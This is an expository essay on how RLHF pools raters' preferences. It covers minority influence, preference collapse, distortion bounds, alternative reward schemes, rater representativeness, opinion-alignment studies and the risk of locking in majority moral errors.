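A developer could pool people's values directly instead of their verdicts. In 2018 researchers proposed this for the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Their method describes each outcome by a list of features, such as how many people die and how old they are. It represents each respondent's values as a list of weights on those features, called a preference vector. The car would then apply the average of all respondents' weights.

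In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) worked out how pooling affects a minority. They considered two groups, each with one preference vector shared by all its members, and assumed that the differences between outcomes point in every direction equally often. The groups then disagree more often as the angle between their vectors grows, on half of all choices at 90 degrees and on five sixths at 150 degrees.

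The averaged vector lies between the other two. The minority's share of disputed cases is the angle from the majority's vector to the average, φ, divided by the angle between the groups, θ. If the minority makes up a share α of the population and all vectors have the same length, then:

tan φ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ)

For a 20% minority at 90 degrees to the majority, tan φ is 0.2/0.8, so φ is 14.0 degrees and the minority wins 14.0/90, or about 16%, of disputed cases. At 150 degrees, tan φ is 0.1/0.627, so φ is 9.1 degrees and the minority wins 9.1/150, or about 6%. A proportional rule would give it 20% at either angle. When the groups point in nearly opposite directions, most of the minority's vector shortens the majority's rather than turning it, so the minority has the least influence on the questions that divide a society most deeply.

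Those figures assume honest reports. If people can misstate their values, the majority can always choose a report that makes the average match its true vector exactly. Feffer and colleagues show that when the minority is 20% and the angle is below about 165 degrees, there is a stable outcome, in which neither group gains by changing its report. In every such outcome, the majority wins all the disputed cases. Members of each group do not need to coordinate for this to happen if they know the group sizes and the direction of the average.

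RLHF doesn't average preference vectors, so the 16% and 6% are not estimates for chatbots. But the incentive to misreport remains, because Borda's rule creates it too. If the 60% who want an open bar pretended to prefer a dry wedding to a side room, B's Borda score would drop from 0.7 to 0.4 and A would win. A paid rater who sees a few unrelated comparisons has little chance to do this, but an organised group of users voting on a public website has more.

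Feffer and colleagues examined two alternatives. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie, but in their two-group setting the majority still wins every disputed case, even when everyone is honest. Drawing one person at random and applying that person's values also removes the incentive to lie, and it gives the 20% minority a 20% chance of deciding. Economists have long objected that this method leaves too much to chance, particularly when deciding who lives.

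### How a narrow lead becomes a monopoly

A chatbot can end up giving only one side of a split opinion even when its reward model records the split perfectly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, describe a prompt on which 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% the other. An accurate reward model scores the first answer only 0.04 higher, but a chatbot trained only to maximise that score will give the first answer every time. The researchers call the near-total loss of the minority's preference "preference collapse".

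The weak drift penalties that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2022 would do little to prevent this. If the starting model gave each answer half the time and training reached its optimum, the answer favoured by 51% of raters would appear 88% of the time with OpenAI's penalty and practically always with Anthropic's. A stronger penalty would keep the chatbot closer to its starting model, which nobody chose to represent the raters. With a penalty weight of 1, if the starting model gave one answer 90% of the time, the finished model would still give it about 90% of the time.

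Better data cannot fix this, because the problem arises after the reward model has scored the answers. Collapse magnifies the lead of whichever answer scores highest, which is not always the one the majority prefers. In the wedding case the side room scores highest, so the model would suggest that compromise to nearly every couple.

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the drift penalty with a bonus for variety. They derive the only form of bonus, apart from minor terms, that makes the trained model's answers match the shares implied by the reward model, so that a 51–49 split among raters becomes a 51–49 split among answers. To avoid rewarding nonsense, they apply the bonus only to text that resembles natural language. In tests on two small open models, the method reduced the distance between the answers and those shares, compared with standard RLHF, from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and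 from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Standard RLHF isn't designed to match the shares, so the comparison shows that the method works as intended, but not that it serves users better.

Matching keeps a minority's preferred answers in the chatbot's output, but which answer a given user gets depends partly on chance. That is reasonable for a suggestion about what to drink, but it would be a poor policy if 10% of raters had preferred an answer with the wrong dose of a medicine. Matching reproduces raters' mistakes as faithfully as their values, so it is suitable only where a developer has some reason to think both answers are worth giving.

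### How much welfare pooling can lose

The Pell Grant example involves one invented population. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how large such losses could be in any population. They assign every user a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer. Distortion is the highest average utility any model could achieve divided by the average utility the trained model achieves, calculated for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means that pooling loses nothing, and a distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the average utility available.

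Suppose that omitting the grant information is worth 1.0 to a well-off student and 0 to a poor one, while including it is worth 0.9 and 1.0. The average is then 0.92 with the information and 0.80 without it, a ratio of 1.15. If well-off students instead valued omitting it at 0.1 and including it at 0, the average loss from omitting it would still be 0.12, but the ratio would be 2.5. The ratio therefore depends on where each person's scale begins as well as on how much people gain or lose.

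Gölz and colleagues also assume that raters choose more reliably when they care more. The chance that a rater picks one answer over another is 1/(1 + e^(−k × difference in utility)), where k measures how consistently people follow their own interests. With k at 1, the well-off students choose almost at random, the poor students lean clearly towards the grant information, and only 47% of all raters choose to omit it. With k at 10, about 73% of the well-off students and almost none of the poor ones choose to omit it, or 58% of all raters. If everyone followed even the slightest preference, the figure would be 80%. Some inconsistency among raters with weak preferences therefore lets the totals reflect how strongly people care, and this effect disappears when everyone always follows their preference.

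Some loss is unavoidable when each user provides only one comparison. Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which a small minority values one answer at 1 and everything else at 0, while the majority attaches a tiny value to every answer except that one. They balance the two groups so that every comparison between two answers splits 50–50. No method can then tell the valuable answer from the others, so none can guarantee a distortion below roughly k/2 when k is large. For k of 5, the limit is about 2.5.

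RLHF's guarantee is weaker. Without a limit on drift, its worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to k and at most with k squared, and the proven upper bound for k = 5 is about 6.4. With a drift limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with k. The reward model fits the pairs raters see most often, and the drift limit may then force a choice between two answers they seldom compared.

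Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee for the average user. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in a head-to-head vote, rather than giving each answer a single score. But this guarantee does not protect minorities. In the wedding case, the open bar beats every alternative, so without a drift limit a model trained this way would recommend it to everyone. If raters consistently followed their preferences, the model would also leave out the grant information.

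These are worst cases, and a real population may be far from them. They matter mainly because a developer who has only comparisons cannot check how close its own raters are to them.

### Remedies that keep track of disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. A wide range signals that something missing from the data, such as who the rater was, strongly affects how people judge the answer. The developer can inspect such answers or train the chatbot cautiously by using the low end of the range.

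The researchers tested the idea on Anthropic's public ratings. For half of these, raters had chosen the more helpful reply, and for the other half the more harmless one. The researchers mixed the two halves without labeling which was which. They then had the reward models score pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher in 25% of cases. One version of the distributional model did so in 32% when they used its average score, but in 13% when they used a score near the bottom of its range. It picked the more helpful reply to ordinary prompts 66% of the time, against 68% for the ordinary model.

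The improvement therefore came from the caution, which the range of scores made possible. The result concerns two conflicting instructions to raters, not social groups. The researchers tested reward models but did not go on to train a chatbot.

Scoring answers by the low end of the range gives a minority something like a veto. The researchers used the score at the lowest 1% of the range, so an answer that a small fraction of raters strongly reject could lose to a duller one that nobody minds. The veto works the same way whether the objectors face real harm or merely dislike a group of people. The ratings in the Pell Grant case look the same whether poor students lose 0.2 or 1.0, so a distributional model can show that users disagree but not how much is at stake.

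### Separate reward models for separate groups

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, use an algorithm that sorts raters into groups by their choices and learns a separate reward model for each group. The developer then trains the chatbot to raise the score of whichever group is currently worst off, a principle known as max-min.

Their argument for this begins with a proof that a single reward model effectively averages the groups' preferences, weighted by size. A group's resulting loss has a minimum, which is larger when the group's preferences are more distinctive, when it makes up a smaller share of the raters, or when the drift penalty is weaker. In an experiment with the small language model GPT-2 and film reviews, most simulated raters cared about positive sentiment and a minority cared about brevity. The chatbot trained on a single reward model wrote very positive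 text and ignored the minority's preference for brevity.

Chakraborty and colleagues report that max-min training served both groups better. This was an easy case because a review can be both positive and short. When one group wants an open bar and another wants no alcohol, raising the lower score means giving the other group less of what it wants.

Max-min training protects every group, however small, and this is also its main drawback. If 99% of users each gained 0.5 from a frank answer about contraception and 1% each lost 0.6, a chatbot trained this way would withhold the answer. The method also offers no way to decide which groups deserve this protection, so a group that wants the chatbot to insult its neighbours counts as much as the neighbours do.

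The method also has to compare scores between groups, but ratings determine only the differences between scores within each group. Suppose each group's score is zero when the chatbot includes the Pell Grant information. Poor students then score −1.0 when the chatbot omits it, so max-min training always includes it. Now suppose each group's score is zero at its worst outcome instead. Well-off students can then score at most 0.1, so they become the group in greatest need, and the optimal policy omits the information 91% of the time. A method meant to protect poor students can therefore harm them because of an arbitrary choice of zero point.

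Data is a further obstacle, because sorting raters into groups requires several verdicts from each person. Gölz and colleagues note that nobody can identify groups from unlabelled users who each make one comparison. Simpler versions of the approach give each reward model a fixed weight and add up the scores. This avoids the veto, but somebody must decide openly how much each group or goal should count. *MPO* (2025), a proposal for combining separately trained models, describes both fixed weights and max-min training as having notable practical limitations.

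All these methods give everyone the same answer, or the same lottery over answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) instead proposes a method that lets the chatbot's answers vary with the groups a user belongs to. The method needs only one comparison per person and allows groups to overlap, so a user can count as both a parent and a young adult. With enough data, it gives every named group the same worst-case guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population.

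They tested it on 3,369 people who had rated four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. They examined six overlapping groups: everybody, and five based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. For each group, they divided the most welfare any single policy could have given it by the welfare it received. In the worst-served group, this ratio averaged 1.08 with the new method, 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.12 when coffees were served at random. Nash learning, which used everyone's pooled preferences, raised average welfare but left the worst-served group further from its best policy than random service did.

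For the grant information, this is the best solution available, since a chatbot that knows a student's family income can give each student the information that helps them. But the developer must know which groups each user belongs to, both in training and in use, which means collecting facts such as income, religion or age. Small groups also need more data, because the error in a group's guarantee grows as its share of users shrinks.

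The approach is less suited to decisions that people share. It would recommend an open bar to a couple from one group and a side room to a couple from the other, even if both were inviting the same relatives.

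## Whether pooled approval shows mainstream norms

A developer might hope that pooled ratings, however it combines them, at least capture ordinary standards of conduct, so that the chatbot doesn't joke at a funeral or read out a colleague's salary. Whether they do depends partly on what counts as a mainstream norm, because "what most people think" can mean several things.

### Four majorities in one office

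Imagine an office of 100 people whose contracts end the working day at five. A new employee asks a chatbot whether she can leave then. Her colleagues' behaviour and opinions are as follows:

| Question about the 100 colleagues | What most of them do or think |
|---|---|
| What do they do? | 80 stay until six |
| What do they personally favour? | 70 think it is fine to leave at five |
| What do they think others favour? | 75 believe that most colleagues disapprove of leaving at five |
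| What do they want a chatbot to tell her? | 65 want it to suggest asking her manager |

The 75 are mistaken, since most of their colleagues don't mind. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately reject a standard but follow it because they think everyone else accepts it. Staying until six is not a mainstream norm because most people in the office don't accept it, even though most act as if they do.

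Now suppose these 100 people have to choose, as raters, between "leave at five" and "stay until six". A rater who gives her own opinion will probably choose "leave at five", and one who reports what she thinks the office expects will probably choose "stay until six". The majority could choose either option, depending on how the raters understand the task.

On some questions there may be no norm to find. For *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) collected 625,000 ethical judgements on 32,000 real-life anecdotes, about 20 each. They aimed to describe people's judgements without claiming they were right. Many of the situations divided opinion. If 11 people out of 20 blame the husband and 9 blame the wife, the more popular verdict is a narrow majority opinion and hardly a standard people expect of one another.

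Anyone who infers a society's norms from a chatbot's behaviour must assume that the raters resemble the society, that they were asked about its norms, and that training passes their answers on to the chatbot without other influences overwhelming them.

### Who the raters are

The raters OpenAI described in 2022 were mostly young graduates, and those Anthropic described that year were mostly white Americans. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) sought a much wider group for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. These included samples of about 300 people each in the United Kingdom and the United States, chosen to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. All the participants spoke English, and the group as a whole was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

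Participants wrote their own prompts, and the researchers encouraged them to raise personal values and controversial subjects. Up to four of 21 language models replied, and participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, one model placed seven places lower among participants in Asia, and a different model placed seven places higher among those in Africa.

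Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting different groups of Americans choose one model for everybody. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited the population poorly, and all-male groups chose worse for the population than representative groups of the same size. More surprisingly, groups of 100 white participants chose models that suited the population as a whole better than those chosen by representative groups. But these models left non-white participants worse off, which a developer checking only average satisfaction would have missed.

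No model was the top choice of a majority of participants. The most popular one in the US sample had a 45% chance of being a participant's top choice in the opening round, well above the 25% expected if participants chose at random among four replies.

These results show that the choice of raters matters, but a ranking of models is only indirect evidence about norms. Participants may have preferred a model because it refused less often or ended with a friendly question, both of which affected the scores. Participants also chose their own topics, so regional differences may partly reflect what they talked about.

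Recruiting more raters helps only if they come from the right population. Suppose 55% of a country thinks it acceptable to ask dinner guests to take off their shoes. A random sample of 100 will show the opposite majority about 13% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 almost never will. But if the raters come from a part of the country where only 40% find it acceptable, a larger sample will make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

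Gârbacea (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, arguing that even with perfect sampling, a pooled score serves an "average user" who may not resemble anyone. If half of users want two sentences and half want two pages, a one-page answer suits neither. This argument is persuasive for matters of taste but less so for norms, because many norms, such as how to queue, only work if everyone follows the same one, including people who would prefer another.

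### What the rating task asks

PRISM's participants used a slider to rate how good an answer was, not whether most people in their country would find the advice acceptable. The researchers deliberately gave them no guidelines on what makes an answer good. This suited a study of personal and cultural differences, but it means that a high score can reflect any of the attitudes in the office example.

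Participants had also said beforehand how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy, creativity and reflecting their values. These answers correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a particular model, so neither set of answers can safely be used in place of the other. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may explain the mismatch.

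Small changes in wording can alter the result even when a rule is explicit. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a policy on dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. They then recruited Mechanical Turk workers to judge 2,000 photographs or comments under each code.

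Some workers answered factual questions, such as whether a dog was large, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation if a worker reported any of the three features the rule prohibited. Other workers read the rule and said whether the photograph or comment broke it. Twenty people judged each item by each method. The two methods should give the same results, since the rule depends only on the three features.

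Under all four codes, people's answers to factual questions implied more violations than their direct judgments of whether a rule was broken. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. A 15-point gap can reverse a majority. For example, if 11 of 20 people say that a spaniel is large but only 8 say that it breaks the rule against large dogs, a developer that keeps the majority's answer would ban the spaniel after asking the first question and admit it after asking the second.

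Balagopalan and colleagues tested some obvious explanations for the gap. Telling the first group the purpose of the judgement, such as keeping dogs that would be out of place out of small indoor spaces, did not close it. It also made no difference whether workers judged the violation before or after identifying the features, or whether the question was about breaking the rule or complying with it. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm someone. Mistakenly calling a spaniel large harms no one if the only purpose is to describe it.

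The difference carried over into machine learning. Models trained on the factual answers predicted violations more often than people did when judging violations directly. The loss of accuracy was about as large as the loss from discarding between 50% and 95% of the training data.

The researchers wrote the codes themselves, so the experiment shows how people apply a given rule, not how to discover the rules a community already has. It still bears on chatbot ratings, because developers may treat questions that get different answers as interchangeable. In similar cases, people have answered questions like "Is this reply rude?" differently from questions like "Does this reply break our politeness rule?" Asking "Which reply do you prefer?" leaves the rater to decide whether politeness matters at all.

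A developer that wants to know about norms can ask about them directly. In the office, it could ask each person whether leaving at five is wrong and what share of colleagues would say it is. If 70 people see nothing wrong with it but most of them expect to be in a minority, comparing the two answers reveals their mistake, which a choice between two chatbot replies cannot do.

### Views that no answer expresses

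Even a representative group answering a well-worded question can only choose from the replies they are shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who tells a chatbot that she is struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on her faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers four secular replies, the ratings will show which one people like best, but not that some would have preferred a religious reply.

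To find out how often this happens, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples matched to each country's population on characteristics such as age, gender, education and region. Participants chose between four replies to each of 60 everyday prompts, including requests for travel tips and help with writing. The researchers had prepared three of the replies, two taking opposite sides on some value and one balanced. The fourth was the ordinary reply of a Llama model made by Meta, where most of the team worked.

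The main analysis used two scales from the World Values Survey, an international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress personal autonomy. In every country, people's choices centred on the balanced replies but spread widely in all directions. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their replies fell on the secular and self-expressive side.

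Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English replies matched only 41% of people's preference scores. They counted everyone who scored at or above the models' lowest score on both contrasts, so the figure includes people whose scores were above the models' range. It does not measure how many people would be happy with the replies.

The comparison probably also exaggerates how varied people are. Each participant saw 20 prompts, about seven for each of these two contrasts. Someone who picked at random from the three prepared replies would typically score about 0.15 from the middle of a scale from 0 to 1, so some of the spread is noise. The models' scores were averaged over many more prompts, so they had less noise. But random choices cannot explain why all 21 models leaned the same way.

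This matters for training because developers usually get candidate answers by running a model several times. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers produced this way included at least one expressing traditional values, and 30% included at least one expressing survival values. When the researchers instead asked a model for four replies representing diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%.

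The researchers then tested whether models could learn a preference from each kind of candidate set. A GPT-4o judge, standing in for human raters, always chose the reply closer to one value, such as tradition. When the candidates came from repeated sampling, including the original PRISM replies from 21 models, the fine-tuned models expressed that value little more than before. They beat the versions that had not been fine-tuned in only about half of head-to-head comparisons, as expected by chance. With deliberately varied candidates, they won about 70% to 90% of the time. The judge applied the same preference throughout, so the difference must have come from the candidates.

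Using a model as the judge makes this a clean test of the candidate answers, but it doesn't measure how consistently people would choose. For that, the team also released Community Alignment, a dataset of about 233,000 comparisons by 3,603 other people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged the same replies on 2,582 of its prompts, and 44% of the comparisons include a written reason. Researchers studying norms can use these overlapping judgments and written reasons to see how opinion divides on a question and why.

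Raters can't choose a reply they weren't shown, even if nearly everyone would have preferred it. If a secular answer to a grieving user gets strong approval, the developer should check which other replies raters saw before concluding that people prefer secular advice.

### Whose opinions tuned models resembled

Several studies have examined whose opinions a trained model resembles. The best known is now mainly of historical interest, because the models it tested have long been retired. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probability that a model gave to each option with the share of people who chose it, both overall and in 60 demographic groups.

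The score for each question is:

similarity = 1 − distance / (number of options − 1)

Distance here means the average number of steps along the scale that the model's probabilities would have to move to match people's answers. Suppose a question has four options from "a great deal" to "not at all", and people divide 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. A model that always picks "a great deal" is 1 step away on average, so it scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. A model that gives all four options an equal chance is half a step away and scores 0.83. A model therefore scores higher when it spreads its answers as people do, and one that always gives the most popular answer can score lower than one that answers at random.

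Some of the results for two OpenAI models were:

| Group of Americans | davinci (no feedback training) | text-davinci-003 (trained on feedback) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

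The untuned model was closest to moderates and people on low incomes, while the tuned model was closest to liberals and people on high incomes. Tuned OpenAI models were also relatively close to well-educated people. Santurkar and colleagues describe this as a shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy Americans, which is correct as a ranking of the groups by how close the model is to them. But the tuned model was further than the untuned one from every group in the table, and it had moved about twice as far from the very conservative as from liberals.

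Much of the drop came from overconfidence. On most questions, text-davinci-003 gave more than 99% of its probability to one option, and it approved of Joe Biden almost without exception. Real liberals disagree with one another far more. The model closely matched liberals and moderates when it was compared with each group's most common answers instead of its full range. The overconfidence looks like the collapse onto a single answer that a weak drift penalty can produce, although the study was not designed to identify the cause.

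By contrast, the answers of AI21's tuned model remained closest to those of moderates and people on low incomes, as the untuned models' were, although it scored a little lower for conservatives than the company's earlier model. Feedback training therefore doesn't always move a model's answers toward those of liberal graduates, and the details of OpenAI's process must have mattered.

Those details may have included the raters. Santurkar and colleagues note that the favoured groups resemble OpenAI's published description of its raters, but caution against a firm conclusion because the company's production data were not public. The resemblance is also loose. Many of those raters came from the Philippines and Bangladesh, which is mostly Muslim, yet the tuned models were comparatively far from the views of American Muslims. OpenAI's instructions and its screening of raters for agreement with its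 researchers could explain the shift equally well.

### Why reward models gave a different answer

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used a similar method on seven openly available reward models in 2024 and got nearly the opposite result. The models were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. They were also relatively close to people with incomes under $30,000.

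Elle used 493 of the Pew questions. The method converts a reward model's scores for a question's options into shares that add up to 1:

share of an option = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all options

Elle then ranked the demographic groups by similarity for each reward model. The rankings were fairly consistent between models, with an average correlation of 0.67 (1 means identical rankings). Agreement was very high for income groups (0.91) and much lower for education (0.42), so the finding about education depends more on the choice of reward model.

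The two studies may not conflict. Elle's formula gives the shares a chatbot would produce if it started with no preference between the options and the developer set the weight on the drift penalty to 1. OpenAI reported a weight of 0.02, which would multiply every gap between scores by 50 if training reached its optimum.

If a reward model scores yes only 0.1 higher than no on a yes-or-no question, the formula gives yes a share of 52%. A chatbot trained on the same scores with a weight of 0.02 would say yes 99% of the time. If 55% of Southerners and 80% of liberals say yes (these percentages are invented), the reward model's share is closer to the Southerners' and the chatbot's is closer to the liberals'. One set of ratings can therefore seem to represent different groups depending on whether a researcher measures the reward model or the chatbot.

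The measure itself may also favour some groups. A model that spreads its answers almost evenly will be closest to whichever group is most evenly divided, whatever that group believes. OpenAI's ada scored higher than davinci, a much larger and stronger model, for every ideological and income group that Santurkar and colleagues list. The weaker model is unlikely to reproduce all of these groups' views more accurately, so its higher scores may come from spreading its answers evenly. Researchers could check by running the same test on a model that answers at random and seeing which groups it appears to represent.

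Differences in training data are another possibility. At least two of the seven reward models, Starling and UltraRM, came from projects that used AI feedback, so some of the preferences they learned came from a language model. The reward models also came from separate projects with their own raters and prompts, which may not resemble those OpenAI used in 2022.

Both tests also differ from ordinary use. A reward model learns to score replies to requests, but Elle gave it survey questions, each followed by a single option such as "a somewhat good thing". Santurkar and colleagues say it is unclear whether opinions measured by multiple choice will show up in conversation. For example, a chatbot that picks "strongly favour" in a survey on gun control might set out both sides when a user asks about the subject.

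In a better experiment, a developer would start with one base model and collect ratings from two groups whose opinions are already known. The developer would train a reward model and a chatbot on each group's ratings, and measure opinions in the base model, both reward models and both chatbots. If the chatbots differed in the same way as the groups, the ratings would be the likely cause.

### What was there before the ratings

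A base model already leans towards some opinions before anyone rates its answers. Santurkar and colleagues found that the untuned models from both companies were all closest in opinion to people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Roman Catholics. They suggest this is because the models learned from similar snapshots of the internet. Reward models usually start as language models too, so they may inherit the same leanings.

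A commenter on the forum post *Can AI learn human societal norms from social feedback* makes the stronger claim that a model's default values are those of the people who wrote the text on the internet and in books, who tend to be younger, educated and slightly left of centre by American standards. The commenter gives no evidence, and the 2023 results for untuned models suggest the opposite on income and politics, if the similarity measure can be trusted. Perhaps the people who write most online do not express the views one would expect, or perhaps the untuned models' answers were too scattered to have a clear leaning.

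Zhang and colleagues found that models leaned less towards secular and self-expressive values in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English, and that some moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi. This could be because the writing in each language differs, or because feedback training took place mostly in English and had less effect in other languages. The study's figures can't separate these two explanations.

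An opinion can remain in a chatbot even if no rater approved it. If few prompts in the training data concern grief or religion, ratings may do little to change how the model handles those topics. A developer therefore can't assume that a view it finds in its finished chatbot, whether mainstream or unpopular, came from the raters.

### Predicting a norm and endorsing it

Language models can be very good at predicting what people consider appropriate. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 555 scenarios that combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 settings, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. A group of 555 Americans had rated the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario received about 40 ratings, and the models tried to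 estimate the average.

GPT-4.5's estimates missed the average rating by 0.68 points on a typical scenario, which was closer than any of the 555 participants' own ratings. When the researchers rounded the models' estimates to whole numbers to match the participants' scale, GPT-4.5 still beat 553 people. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 96%.

The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because the models estimated the average while the participants gave their own ratings. The reported margin of error implies that individual ratings of a scenario typically had a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the typical gap between a participant's rating and the average would have been about 1.6 points, even if every participant knew the average exactly. Strimling and colleagues argue that the tasks are comparable because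 people who rate appropriateness are mostly estimating a shared standard, but they also recommend giving people and models the same task in future.

GPT-5's estimates accounted for 91% of the variation in average ratings between scenarios, but the models also made some mistakes. People rated reading in church at 6.4, presumably because they thought of hymnbooks and scripture, while GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7. All four models overestimated how acceptable people found kissing at the cinema, perhaps because it is common in films and novels. The models tended to err in the same direction, so a developer who used one to check another could miss their shared mistakes.

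All the participants were American. Strimling and colleagues caution that models might do worse in societies that are culturally distant from the United States.

A model can learn a norm without recommending it. The Llama model that Zhang and colleagues used rarely expressed traditional values by default, but did so readily when asked for diverse replies. Similarly, a model might correctly predict that most people in a town disapprove of unmarried couples living together, yet tell a couple who ask for advice that there is nothing wrong with it.

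Tests of norm prediction can't show whether a model would advise people to follow the norms it predicts. *NormGym* (2026) has seven language-model agents work out 50 norms by interacting with others. At each of 200 steps, another model grades how accurately an agent's stated belief describes the norm. An agent could therefore get full marks for describing a norm that it would never advise anyone to follow.

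Ratings blur this distinction further. Suppose a user asks whether people in her husband's village will be offended if she does not change her surname. One reply correctly says that most will be, and another says that nobody should mind. A rater who prefers the second may think it is true, or may dislike the custom and want the chatbot to oppose it. The developer could avoid this confusion by checking predictions about the village against a survey and using ratings only to decide what the chatbot should advise.

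The forum post, whose writer claims no expertise, raises the worry that a model trained on social feedback will come to treat whatever most people believe as true. It suggests rewarding models for pointing out that a view is controversial and for acknowledging the other side, without rewarding or penalizing the views themselves. That would help the woman with the surname, who could learn what the villagers think without being told to agree. But somebody would still have to decide what counts as controversial, and true claims can be widely disputed too.

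Even an accurate prediction can mislead if the survey behind it mixes personal views with guesses about other people's. Strimling and colleagues asked how appropriate a behaviour was, a question participants could answer either way. If colleagues in the office rated leaving at five by what they thought everyone else expected, a model could predict their ratings perfectly and still lead the new employee to believe that leaving then would be frowned upon. She would stay until six with 80 colleagues, most of whom wouldn't have minded if she had gone home.

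## When most raters hold a mistaken or regressive view

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot that follows a society's mainstream norms exactly. Those norms may still be wrong. Critics of approval training argue from this possibility roughly as follows:

1. Majorities have held moral views that most people now judge wrong, and today's majorities probably hold some too.
2. Raters judge answers by the views they hold at the time.
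3. Training reproduces those views in a chatbot, which passes them on to its users.
4. Approval training can therefore entrench a society's present errors.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn in *ProgressGym* of value lock-in, in which a set of values becomes so dominant and persistent that alternatives fade away.

The premises don't establish that the chatbot would entrench a mistaken view. If it only repeats the view, a developer can retrain it once opinion has changed. To entrench the view, the chatbot would also have to slow that change.

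It is hard to dispute that majorities can hold mistaken moral views, since majorities in many societies once accepted slavery. But people judge the past by their present values, so any large change of opinion will look to them like the correction of an error. Deciding which majority was right takes a separate standard, such as the principle that nobody may own another person. Induction from the past makes it plausible that today's majorities are also mistaken about some things, but a developer can't tell from this which current views to distrust.

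### A chatbot trained in 1958

When the polling company Gallup first asked Americans in 1958 whether they approved of marriage between Black and white people, 4% approved and 94% disapproved (Carroll, 2007, *Most Americans Approve of Interracial Marriages*). By 2021, 94% approved (Gallup, 2021, *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%*).

Imagine that chatbots had existed throughout. A woman writes that her son is engaged to someone of another race and asks whether she should go to the wedding. Answer A advises her to go and welcome the bride. Answer B advises her to stay away. Suppose that raters divide as Gallup's respondents did, leaving out those with no opinion, and that the starting model gives each answer half the time. With a drift penalty of 0.2, the formula in the first section gives these results:

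| Year | Approve | Disapprove | Raters who choose B | Finished chatbot gives B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 4% | 94% | 96% | practically always |
| 1968 | 20% | 73% | 78% | 99.8% |
| 1983 | 43% | 50% | 54% | 68% |
| 1991 | 48% | 42% | 47% | 34% |
| 2007 | 77% | 17% | 18% | less than 0.1% |

If people of every race have the same right to marry whom they choose, the chatbots of 1958 and 1968 would have given regressive advice to almost every parent who asked. The table therefore supports the claim that training reproduces majority errors. With a weak penalty, training exaggerates both the errors and the recovery from them, so a regularly retrained chatbot would have abandoned the prejudice faster than the public did. The danger would have come from a developer who was still using the 1968 ratings in 1991.

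A real starting model would not have been neutral, because it would have learned from the writing of its time. The 1958 figure is also incomplete, since Carroll's table gives the same percentages for white Americans and the whole population that year and none for Black respondents. In 1968, the first year with separate figures, 56% of Black respondents approved, compared with 17% of white respondents. The national figure was 20%, so pooling almost hid a majority view within the group that the prejudice harmed most.

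### What different instructions could have done

A fair objection to the second premise is that raters judge answers rather than vote on policy. Someone who disapproves of a marriage can still think a chatbot should tell the couple where they can hold the wedding.

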